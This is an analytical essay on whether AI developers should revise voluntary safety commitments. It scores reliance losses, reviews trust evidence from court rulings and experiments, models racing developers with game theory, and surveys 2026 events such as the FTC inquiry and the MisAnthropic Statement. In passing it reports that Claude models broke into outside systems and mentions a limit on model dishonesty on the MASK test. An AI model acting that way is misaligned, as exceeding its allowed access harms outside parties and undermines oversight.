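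The FTC has also objected to a company changing its terms for people who had already acted on them. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, had promised not to rent out customers' personal details without their consent. It rented them to marketers anyway, then rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. In 2004 the FTC alleged that it was unfair to apply the new policy to details collected under the old one. The company settled without a court ruling, but the principle is useful for safety commitments. A developer could apply a weaker policy to new customers while keeping the old terms for those who had signed long contracts because of those terms.

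In 2026 the FTC began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. The inquiry became public on 30 September amid scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026). Two weeks later, the agency sent both companies civil subpoenas. *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* (The News International, 2026) reports that the agency wanted records on subjects including safety incidents, privacy policies and the risks of autonomous AI. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

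A demand for documents or testimony is not an accusation, and the reported subjects do not include abandoned commitments. If the FTC did pursue a company for abandoning a commitment, it would have to show that the promise mattered to consumers. That might be easy for a promise about how a chatbot handles private conversations, but it would be harder for a promise to pause training, which few subscribers are likely to have considered when they signed up.

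### Scoring reliance

Because the law reaches so few of these losses, a developer should estimate them for itself before revising a commitment. For each group it needs to ask how much the group stands to lose, how likely it is that the group relied on the promise, what share of the loss the group could not recover, and whether the developer should have foreseen the reliance. Multiplying the answers gives the loss to count:

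loss counted = amount at stake × chance of reliance × share not recoverable × foreseeability

Foreseeability is 1 if the developer invited the reliance, 0.5 if it should have expected it, and 0 if it had no reason to. Promissory estoppel supports including foreseeability, as does the phrase in *Casey* about relying reasonably.

Suppose that at the end of 2023 OpenAI had considered openly withdrawing its compute pledge. The figures below are invented, except for the size of the team, which comes from Kahn. Each of the 25 researchers had a $400,000 stake in the pledge, the value of the jobs and projects they had passed up.

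| Who | Amount at stake ($ million) | Chance of reliance | Share not recoverable | Foreseeability | Loss counted ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers on the team | 10 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Outside groups that left the problem to OpenAI | 10 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Legislators who put off rules on safety research | 40 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Customers who chose OpenAI for its safety work | 20 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
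| **Total (*R*)** | | | | | **7.1** |

The outside groups get the highest score for foreseeability because OpenAI said it planned to share its results broadly. If the company followed *Dobbs* and counted only the researchers and customers, the total would fall to 4.1. Someone who thinks an unforeseen loss matters as much as a foreseen one would set foreseeability to 1 for every group, which would raise the total to 8.7.

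The least certain figure is the chance that legislators relied on the pledge. If it were 40% instead of 10%, their loss would be 6.0 and the total 11.6. OpenAI could easily have narrowed that uncertainty by asking the staff of the relevant committees. A developer that cannot defend such exact figures can score each column high, medium or low.

The tally can also show how to make a revision less harmful. Kahn reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing equity they had already earned unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's equity and was changing the terms. But a researcher who feared losing equity would have found it harder to leave, and so harder to recover from a broken promise. If several months' notice and the freedom to leave with their equity had reduced the unrecoverable share for researchers from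 0.5 to 0.2, their loss would have fallen to 1.6 and the total to 4.7.

A developer may not know what people gave up, so it should show the draft table to the groups listed in it and let them correct the figures before it decides.

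## Estimate the effect on trust

The decision rule also includes *K*, the credibility a developer loses by revising a commitment. Both sides in an argument over a revision tend to make confident claims about this loss with little evidence. The evidence that exists comes mostly from courts, politicians and laboratory games, and only partly applies to AI developers.

### Overruling under fire

The three justices who kept the core of *Roe* in *Casey* also feared that overruling *Roe* would damage the Supreme Court. The Court cannot buy support and has little power to force obedience, so it depends on legitimacy, the justices' term for people's acceptance of the Court as fit to say what the law means.

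The justices thought the public could tolerate some overruling, but that if the Court overruled too often, people would conclude that the law depended on who the judges were. They also thought that if the Court overruled a decision meant to settle a bitter national dispute, it would seem to be surrendering to pressure unless it had "the most compelling reason". They compared such a decision to a promise, because some people had made sacrifices to accept *Roe*, trusting the Court to stand by it. The promise could lapse if people came to understand the issue in a fundamentally different way, but not because the decision's opponents had kept up their campaign.

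Rehnquist, dissenting in *Casey*, thought this gave protesters a strange influence, since the Court would keep a bad decision because people were attacking it. He added that in the school segregation and minimum-wage cases, which his colleagues admired, the Court had "enhanced its stature by acknowledging and correcting its error". When the Court finally overruled *Roe* in *Dobbs*, Alito wrote that judges should not let the public's likely reaction affect their decisions. That is reasonable advice for a judge, but it doesn't settle whether the Court in *Casey* had predicted the reaction correctly.

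### The Supreme Court's standing after Dobbs

Pollsters had been asking about the Court for years, so we can compare its standing before and after the ruling. But Politico published a leaked draft of Alito's opinion on 2 May 2022, more than seven weeks before the ruling, which complicates the comparison.

| Pollster and measure | Before the leak | Between the leak and the ruling | After the ruling |
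| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marquette Law School: approve of the Court | 54% (March 2022) | 44% (May 2022) | 38% (July 2022) |
| Gallup: "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence | 36% (mid-2021) | 25% (June 2022) | 27% (June 2023) |
| Pew Research Center: favourable view | 54% (January 2022) | – | 48% (August 2022) |

Marquette and Gallup each interviewed about 1,000 adults per poll, and Pew interviewed more than 7,000 in August 2022. In Marquette's polls, approval of the Court fell by 16 points in four months, including 10 points before the Court ruled. People may have been reacting to the expected decision or to the leak itself. Approval had also fallen by 17 points between September 2020 and September 2021, so *Dobbs* was not the only reason the Court lost approval.

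Pew found that favourable views of the Court fell from 46% to 28% among Democrats but rose from 65% to 73% among Republicans. If the break with precedent itself had bothered people, some Republicans should have thought less of the Court too. Most people seem to have judged the Court by whether they liked the result.

Approval is also different from legitimacy in the sense *Casey* meant. Political scientists measure legitimacy by asking, for example, whether people would strip the Court of some of its powers if it kept making unpopular decisions. Many had thought that a store of goodwill protected the Court from any one ruling. *Losing Legitimacy* (Gibson, 2024) found that *Dobbs* did sizeable damage even on this stricter measure. *Has the Supreme Court Become Just Another Political Branch?* (Levendusky et al., 2024) used surveys covering nearly two decades and found that after *Dobbs*, Democrats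 and Republicans divided sharply over the Court's legitimacy as well as its performance.

These surveys can't separate the effect of overruling from the effect of losing abortion rights, but an experiment can. In *Courting the Public*, Zink, Spriggs and Scott (2009) described court rulings to participants and varied whether the judges had followed precedent. Participants were more willing to accept rulings that followed precedent. So the Court in *Casey* was probably right that overruling itself does harm, though the polls suggest that the harm is small compared with the effect of liking or disliking the outcome.

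For an AI developer, an average can hide a loss of trust among the people it needs to believe its next promise. Someone who wants AI to advance faster may think better of a company that drops a pause commitment, while someone who joined its staff because of the commitment may think much worse of it. In a poll, these two reactions could cancel out.

### Leaders who back down

Political scientists call the penalty for backing down an audience cost. Tomz (2007) measured it in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* by telling a national sample of Americans about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Some read that the president stayed out from the start, and others that the president threatened to use force and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded either way, but disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher when the president had made the threat.

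Levendusky and Horowitz (2012), in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*, used a similar story to test whether a good excuse reduces the penalty for backing down. They varied the president's party, the reaction of other politicians, and whether the president said new information had shown that intervention would be a mistake. Citing new information reduced the penalty considerably, while the president's party made little difference.

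This is encouraging for a developer whose circumstances have really changed, but a later experiment suggests that weaker excuses also work. *Is There a Trump Effect*, a survey experiment run during the 2016 presidential transition, found that Donald Trump and Barack Obama could each reduce the penalty for backing down by saying it was "in America's interest". Even Democrats accepted this from Trump. People can accept such a phrase without examining any evidence, so a mild public reaction to a revision is weak proof that the reasons were good. The penalty for inconsistency may also vary with the setting. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?*, which replicates another experiment on leaders who go back on their word, concludes that earlier research may have overstated the importance of that penalty.

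A company should expect less benefit from an excuse than these presidents got. A developer often profits from revising a commitment, whereas a president usually has no financial interest in avoiding a war. Participants in an experiment also have little reason to doubt the new information, because it is part of the story, but rivals and former employees will dispute a real company's account. The results probably apply better to customers and voters than to researchers who study safety frameworks.

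### Whether trust recovers

*Promises and Lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) examines what happens after someone behaves badly. More than 200 participants played a game over several rounds with a partner whose moves the experimenters had set in advance. In each round, the participant could keep $6 or pass it to the partner. If passed, the $6 became $18, and the partner could return $9 or keep everything. The partner kept everything at first, then later repeatedly returned $9.

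The experimenters had the partner falsely assure some participants that their money would be returned, while others received no assurance before losing it. After the losses, some participants got an apology or a promise to behave better. Those who hadn't been lied to came to trust the partner again once they had seen enough good behaviour, and a promise sped this up. Those who had been lied to never fully recovered their trust, even with an apology, a new promise and the same run of good behaviour.

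A developer that changes its mind has not necessarily lied. But outsiders are in much the same position as the participants, who could see that their partner had said one thing and done another, but not what the partner had intended. The safest course is to withdraw the promise before acting against it, so that nobody relies on an assurance that no longer holds.

The game makes trust look easier to regain than it would be for a company. Participants saw every move within a single session and had only a few dollars at stake. Outsiders can't usually see whether a developer applied its safeguards to a model, and years may pass before a commitment is tested again. A developer that wants to regain trust through good behaviour therefore has to let someone check that behaviour, for example by giving an outside evaluator access to its records.

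### The statement against Anthropic

Anthropic removed its pause commitment on 24 February 2026. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised an open letter called *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning of the dangers, and of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. They also write that the company has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that serves its interests, and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company".

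*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November. They include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart (economics) and Sheldon Lee Glashow (physics), the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the legal scholars Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned about AI, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

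The statement does not mention the pause commitment, but the organisers cited it separately. Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the Center for AI Safety accused Anthropic of promoting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. So the revision was one of the organisers' reasons, but a signature does not show which reason persuaded the signer. Verdon, for example, is unlikely to have minded the loss of a promise to pause.

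Some of the critics had also distrusted Anthropic before the revision, so they had little trust left to lose. In November 2025, Mikhail Samin, another signatory, accused the company's leaders of deception in *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?* When Anthropic changed the policy, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, argued that the company had always fallen short on preventing harm, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*.

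Other events between February and November could also have reduced trust in Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the researcher Jacob Coxon was resigning because he thought Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other than about safety. Claude models had broken into outside systems, and Anthropic later walked back a letter it had sent Congress about the incidents. The company had also drafted a federal bill that would have overridden parts of state AI laws. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays nine complaints by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, only one of which is about the revised safety framework.

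Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin in October. By Mowshowitz's account, he defended the revision as necessary for flexibility and conceded the company could have handled three of the other matters better, including the letter and the draft bill. He also listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as strict safeguards against biological weapons and support for California's SB 53. After the statement appeared, a spokesperson told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre, though Nolan did not present this as a reply to the signatories. In an essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

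It is unfair to say that Anthropic revised the policy "quietly" in February. The company announced the revision, and Holden Karnofsky, who had argued for it internally, published a long explanation the same day, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset and admitted that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

The clearest sign that this revision reduced trust is a reply to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind them in this way. He is in the same position as the participants who had received a false assurance, even if the employees believed what they told him. His complaint is one person's recollection, but it is about the commitment itself, unlike most of the criticism in November.

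### Polls on trust in developers

Polls show that Americans distrust AI companies in general. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, nearly three in four respondents said technology firms were doing too little to prevent harm (International Business Times, *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI*, 2026). Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025, but the question covered every business that uses AI.

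In a survey reported in The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026), more than three in four Americans aged 18 to 34 did not trust Amodei to act responsibly with AI. About 70% distrusted OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies had not recently dropped a pause commitment. The gap of roughly five points might be an effect of the revision, but it might equally reflect the cybersecurity incidents or have existed for years.

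To isolate the revision's effect on trust, a pollster would need to have asked the same question about Anthropic before and after February. The Axios Harris reputation poll first included the company in 2026, so it has no earlier score to compare (The Washington Times, 2026). Pew Research Center (2026) finished a large survey on AI the day before the revision. If Pew repeats the questions, that survey could serve as a baseline, but only for attitudes to AI companies in general.

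Even a perfectly timed national poll would probably miss the effect, because so few people follow Anthropic closely. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 51% of 1,690 adults had heard of Claude and 90% had heard of ChatGPT. In the Pew survey, 6% had used Claude (The Next Web, 2026). Suppose, generously, that one adult in ten heard about the revision and that trust in Anthropic fell by 20 percentage points among them. The national figure would fall by only 2 points (0.1 × 20). The margin of error on the difference between two polls of Verasight's size is about 3.4 points, so the drop would be too small to distinguish from sampling error.

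A developer estimating *K* should therefore ignore the national average and interview people who base decisions on its promises, such as legislators' staff, safety researchers, large customers and its own employees. It would learn more from even a few dozen interviews than from another national poll.

### Keeping a promise that nobody believes

Some people who follow AI companies think that a developer that does not intend to honour a promise will keep more trust by withdrawing it openly than by leaving it in place. In their view, the promise is already damaging the developer's credibility, because people who see through it discount everything else the company says. Anyone who still believes the promise will feel cheated when the company breaks it. Withdrawing it early spares them a worse surprise and does little further harm to trust among the sceptics, who expected nothing.

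The $6 experiment supports part of this, since people forgave a loss more readily than a loss accompanied by a lie. But the argument also requires that a later breach be likely enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an open withdrawal lowers trust by 20 points among people who believed the promise, and that breaking the promise when it falls due would lower it by 50. Withdrawing is then better for trust if the chance of a later breach is above 40% (20 ÷ 50). The number of believers doesn't affect this threshold because it multiplies both losses equally, so a developer can't settle whether to withdraw by saying that hardly anyone took the promise seriously.

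The deciding factor is the chance of a breach, which the developer largely controls. A company that defends a withdrawal by saying it would have broken the promise anyway is admitting that it could not be relied on to keep its word under pressure. *Casey* suggests why this could damage trust more widely. People who see an institution give up a commitment just as it becomes difficult will expect it to do the same with its other commitments. The company could instead have made the promise easier to keep, for instance by giving an outside body the power to enforce it.

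Knowing what people expected before the revision would help. Legislators' staff and safety researchers learned almost nothing new from it if they had privately put the chance of Anthropic ever pausing at 5%, but a great deal if they had put it at 60%. A developer or an independent pollster could collect such estimates every year, before anyone knows which promise will come under pressure.

Researchers could test the rest with an experiment that describes a company that has promised to pause, varies what it does next, and asks participants how far they trust its other promises. The company would either honour the promise, withdraw it openly because of new evidence about the danger, withdraw it openly because of competitors, or leave it in place but ignore it until a journalist finds out. Detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between any two versions would take about 1,570 people per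 version, or roughly 6,300 in all. If the argument for open withdrawal is right, trust in the other promises should hold up after an open withdrawal, especially among people who had doubted the original promise. If the argument in *Casey* is right, that trust should fall even among people who agree that the pause was a bad idea.

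## Estimate the effect on other developers

Rival developers also read each other's commitments and, unlike customers and voters, they can respond to a revision by weakening their own safeguards. That could do more harm than everything the reviser counted in *R* and *K*, or no harm if the rivals were never going to be careful.

### Two games that differ by one number

Two developers each decide whether to be careful, which means holding a model back until its safeguards are ready, or to race. The table gives one developer's payoff in invented units that combine its profit, its influence and its own stake in avoiding a disaster. The other developer faces the same payoffs, which exclude harm to the public.

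| The developer | Its rival | Payoff in the assurance game | Payoff in the prisoner's dilemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is careful | Is careful | 10 | 10 |
| Is careful | Races | 2 | 2 |
| Races | Is careful | 8 | 13 |
| Races | Races | 5 | 5 |

The assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma differ here only in what a developer gets by racing past a careful rival. In the assurance game it gets 8, which is less than the 10 it would get by being careful too, so each developer prefers to be careful if the other is. In the prisoner's dilemma it gets 13, so each developer gains by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both were careful than if both raced.

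A commitment matters because it changes what a rival expects the developer to do. Suppose the rival thinks there is an 80% chance that the developer will be careful, then lowers its estimate to 50% when the developer withdraws its commitment.

| Game and rival's estimate | Rival's expected payoff if careful | Rival's expected payoff if it races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assurance game, 80% | 8.4 | 7.4 |
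| Assurance game, 50% | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, 80% | 8.4 | 11.4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, 50% | 6.0 | 9.0 |

In the assurance game, the revision leads the rival to stop cooperating and start racing. The developer then does better by racing too, and each gets 5 instead of 10. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival was already racing, so the developer got 2 by keeping its promise and gets 5 by dropping it. Anthropic's argument that a company which pauses alone loses its influence fits the prisoner's dilemma well.

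So the case for durable commitments depends on which game the developers are playing. Even in the assurance game, a revision changes the rival's behaviour only if it pushes the rival's estimate below 60%, the point at which being careful and racing are worth the same. A fall from 95% to 70% has no effect, and a rival whose estimate was already 40% would have been racing anyway. Anthropic's rivals may have been in that position. Williams and Freund already thought the company was unlikely to pause, and in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* Karnofsky points out that Anthropic had always warned it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

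### Which game developers are playing

The prize for racing past a careful rival might be far more than 13 if the first company to automate AI research would gain a lead that nobody could close. It might be less than 8 if racing could cause a disaster that ruined the racer too, or if customers and regulators punished the racer.

Developers' public statements don't settle which game they are in. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested no company could slow down alone without regulation. A developer could say this in either game, since being careful alone has a payoff of only 2 in both. It would be more informative to ask whether they would slow down if they could see that their rivals had. Anthropic has promised to do so in some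 circumstances, which suggests that it sees itself in an assurance game. If so, it should be especially reluctant to make its promises look easy to revise.

But one developer whose incentives match the prisoner's dilemma can cause the others to race. Cooperation also gets harder as the number of developers grows. Suppose a developer is 85% confident that each of its four rivals will be careful, and treats their choices as independent. It will be careful itself only if it is at least 60% confident that all four will be. Its confidence in all four is 52% (0.85⁴), so it races.

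A developer considering a revision can add the expected damage from its rivals' responses to the right-hand side of the decision rule. In the earlier example of the outside laboratory, the developer needed to be about 81% sure that the test was useless. A 20% chance that a rival would respond by dropping a useful safeguard, causing damage of 40, adds 8 to the right-hand side and raises the required confidence to about 86%.

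### Judges who respect each other's decisions

The Supreme Court has no competitors, but judges depend on one another much as AI developers do. In *Social Constraint or Implicit Collusion?* (1993), Erin O'Hara considered judges who disagree about the law and want their own decisions to last. If they ignore each other's precedents, the rules keep changing and none of them has much influence. If they follow each other's precedents, each accepts some rules they dislike but keeps some they prefer. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and judges can escape it because they face it repeatedly.

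Eric Rasmusen (1994), in *Judicial Legitimacy as a Repeated Game*, applied the idea to judges who succeed one another. Each judge follows the decisions of former judges because later judges will ignore the decisions of any judge who doesn't follow precedent, so nobody has to enforce the practice. However, a court where nobody follows precedent can be just as stable, since a judge who expects to be ignored anyway gains nothing by following it.

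By the same reasoning, developers in a prisoner's dilemma can cooperate if the game is repeated. Suppose each developer is careful until one of them races, after which they all race permanently. A developer that races first gets 13 instead of 10 in that round, but 5 less in every later round. Being careful is the better choice if, after each round, the chance of another is above 37.5%. Repetition therefore makes it possible for a revision to break cooperation even in the prisoner's dilemma.

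This account fits developers in some respects. They release new models often, watch each other closely and can respond to each other's decisions within months. Anthropic has also wanted others to copy its standards, much as a judge wants others to follow his precedents.

The analogy with judges is weaker where one round could decide everything. No judge wins permanent control of the law in a single case, but a developer may believe that its next model will give it a permanent lead, leaving it no reason to worry about later rounds. This belief becomes more plausible as AI gets closer to automating its own development, so cooperation may fail just when the public most needs it.

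Judges also publish their decisions, so their colleagues know when one of them has overruled a precedent. But a developer's rivals may never learn that it has cut its safety tests. If the chance of another round is 50%, cheating gains a developer 3 immediately, and being caught loses it 5 on average in later rounds. Rivals would therefore have to catch at least 60% of breaches to make cheating unprofitable.

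Retaliation is also more dangerous among developers than among judges. Judges who ignore a colleague's precedents mostly reduce that colleague's influence, but developers who respond to a breach by racing endanger the public. It would be safer to punish only the offender, for example by excluding it from arrangements for sharing information about security threats.

If judges treated every overruling as a breach, nobody could correct an error without encouraging the others to ignore precedent. Requiring a special justification helps because a judge who gives reasons that colleagues can check shows them that the overruling is a correction. Similarly, a developer could show rivals its evidence before revising a commitment, so that they don't mistake the revision for the start of a race. Evidence about the danger is more likely to persuade them than a complaint about costs.

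### Formal models of AI races

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI would not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, and the team furthest ahead after this delay wins. The model also includes "enmity", which is 0 if a team doesn't care who wins and 1 if losing to a rival would be as bad as a disaster.

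When two teams know each other's abilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it chose more, the other team would cut its own safety to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the teams are level, both choose a safety level of 0.

Surprisingly, the danger in the race model grows as teams learn more about each other's abilities, because a team that knows the race is close has more reason to cut safety. For commitments, this suggests that what developers disclose matters. Telling a rival that safeguards are in place can reassure it, while telling it how capable the next AI system is may make it move faster. The race model gives a more pessimistic result than the repeated game because it has only one race and its teams cannot make promises.

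The Anh Han, Tom Lenaerts and colleagues (2022) added promises in *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development*. Developers in their model could join an agreement to act safely, and only those that joined and then broke it were punished. Punishing all risky behaviour sometimes held back innovation that would have been worth the risk. Voluntary agreements with penalties gave good results in all the short races considered.

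In the prisoner's dilemma above, racing yields exactly 3 more than being careful whatever the rival does, so a penalty of more than 3 for breaking the agreement makes it worth keeping. A promise with no penalty has no effect, as in Lohmann's model of central banks. Current safety frameworks fall short of this arrangement because a developer can usually amend its promise and then do what the promise used to forbid.

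### Conditional commitments now in use

Some developers take their rivals' behaviour into account in their commitments. Anthropic does so in an appendix to the RSP that covers three scenarios. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a clause on careless competitors.

| Clause | Condition | What the developer will do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: in the lead | Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
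| Anthropic: careful competitors | Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| Anthropic: a better safeguard elsewhere | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
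| OpenAI: a careless competitor | Another developer builds or releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own requirements |

OpenAI can use its clause only if it rigorously confirms what the competitor has done and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and share evidence that they are stronger.

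In all four cases the developer decides whether the condition holds. Anthropic also decides what "highly capable" means, because it ties the term to its own threshold for automated AI research, which it revised in April and again in July 2026. Under the July version, a model does not cross the threshold if the overall rate of AI progress is constant or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. AI could therefore be doing a large part of the research without triggering Anthropic's promises about being in the lead and about careful competitors. In April Anthropic added that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but rivals can't rely much on that statement.

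Anthropic promises to publish what it knows about competitors' abilities and safeguards if it judges that the industry's models pose a high risk and justifies going ahead partly because competitors' models are dangerous too. If that comparison with competitors plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the risk report. Neither rule requires an outsider to confirm the comparison.

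OpenAI's duty to share supporting information gives outsiders more to examine. But OpenAI can also take competitors into account without invoking the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' models. A careless rival could therefore lead OpenAI to accept weaker safeguards in an ordinary decision. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but the special conditions for an adjustment don't apply to this factor.

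If every developer adopted OpenAI's clause, standards could fall, but not without limit. Suppose two careful developers have safeguards rated 10, and a third releases a dangerous model with safeguards rated 4. Both careful developers could weaken their safeguards to just above 4, but no further. They couldn't start a decline without the third, because each would first have to find that the other lacked comparable safeguards.

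If developers misjudge each other's safeguards, they could keep lowering their own with no floor. Suppose two developers both start at a safeguard level of 10, and each underestimates the other's level by 20% and sets its own just above that estimate. One drops to about 8, the other then drops to about 6.4, and the first drops again to about 5.1, although each believes it is the more careful of the two. The requirement to confirm the facts rigorously is meant to prevent this, but developers keep many security measures secret, which makes them hard to confirm.

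The requirement not to increase overall risk has a similar weakness. If five developers each raise the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, each may honestly call its own contribution insignificant, even though together they raise it by about five points. Williams and Freund warned that using the escape clause in the old RSP would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that its marginal effect on risk was small. OpenAI's clause creates the same incentive, and it doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the competitor improves.

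Anthropic's clause on careful competitors would fail differently. If every developer adopted it, all of them could wait for strong evidence that the others had moved first, and standards might never rise, though they would not fall. In an assurance game, developers can get stuck either being careful or racing, so the starting point matters a great deal. Williams and Freund point out that the old RSP started with strong safeguards and allowed Anthropic to lower them if competitors were lax, whereas the new one starts lower and rises only if competitors are careful or Anthropic has a clear lead.

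The clause about better safeguards is more promising, because it can raise standards one measure at a time. Williams and Freund think it supports a "race to the top" and hope other companies will copy it. But the clause covers only safeguards that Anthropic could adopt as cheaply as its competitor did, and a pause is unlikely to qualify.

A developer could avoid most of these problems by keeping the stronger safeguards as the default and letting an outside evaluator decide whether a competitor's conduct justifies an exception. The exception could end when the competitor adopts the stronger safeguards.

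### What other developers did after February 2026

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. *Silent Revision* compares the old and new frameworks of five other developers that revised theirs in 2026. Microsoft revised its framework in February and xAI on 30 June. Some of the others may also have revised theirs before Anthropic did.

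| Developer | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Naver | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| xAI | 24 | 10 | 10 |

Meta made the change that most resembles Anthropic's. It had promised not to release a model that it rated high-risk, and now it may deploy one if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate. Meta already had to work on reducing the risk to that level under the old text, so the change is smaller than it appears. xAI had required its models to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK, and replaced this limit with a general promise to judge whether risks are acceptable. Microsoft now discusses possible improvements to its framework at least every 12 months instead of every six.

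These figures do not show a general retreat following Anthropic's lead. Of the 102 changes that the five companies made to existing commitments in these revisions, 61 (60%) weakened the commitment. In the earlier revisions that the study traced, 66 of the 87 changes by developers other than Anthropic (76%) weakened the commitment. The comparison is rough because different companies revised their frameworks in each period and the counts give minor and major commitments equal weight.

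In the explanations quoted in the study, no company cites Anthropic's change. Microsoft attributed its new schedule to regulatory obligations, Meta recorded its change in a changelog, and xAI published no explanation. The lack of any mention of Anthropic is weak evidence that it had no influence, because a company that copied a rival's retreat would have little reason to say so.

Developers were already making their promises depend on each other, so Anthropic's revision may be as much a result of that trend as a cause of it. Earlier versions of Anthropic's RSP had escape clauses, OpenAI adopted its adjustment clause in April 2025, and Google DeepMind had begun before 2026 to consider a model's risk relative to competitors' models in its deployment decisions.

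OpenAI instead published a separate document in 2026 explaining how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The document describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of OpenAI's approach, so the framework's adjustment clause remains available.

### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

If developers are in an assurance game, a joint commitment could help because no developer has to go first. Two agreements in autumn 2026 tried this.

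On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reports that the accord sets out four layers of oversight and calls for both internal and external audits, and that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. For now, it creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

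Outside auditors could help sustain cooperation by making cheating easier to detect. But the reported terms concern how companies supervise themselves. They include no shared capability threshold and no duty to hold back a model whose safeguards aren't ready, so a company could comply fully and still race. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The auditors would do more for cooperation if they could also tell a company's rivals whether its safeguards were in place.

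The French president's office published the second agreement on 9 November (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). The signatories declare that "No actor, be it a State, a company or an international organization" can manage all the risks alone (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). France, Canada, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands signed it, along with ten companies. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere among the companies, and Microsoft also signed.

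*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The alerts could help developers learn about shared dangers. But the signatories set no deadlines or common limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the agreement had no effective means of enforcement. Because each company can decide when outside testing is "appropriate", its rivals can't tell whether it has broken that promise.

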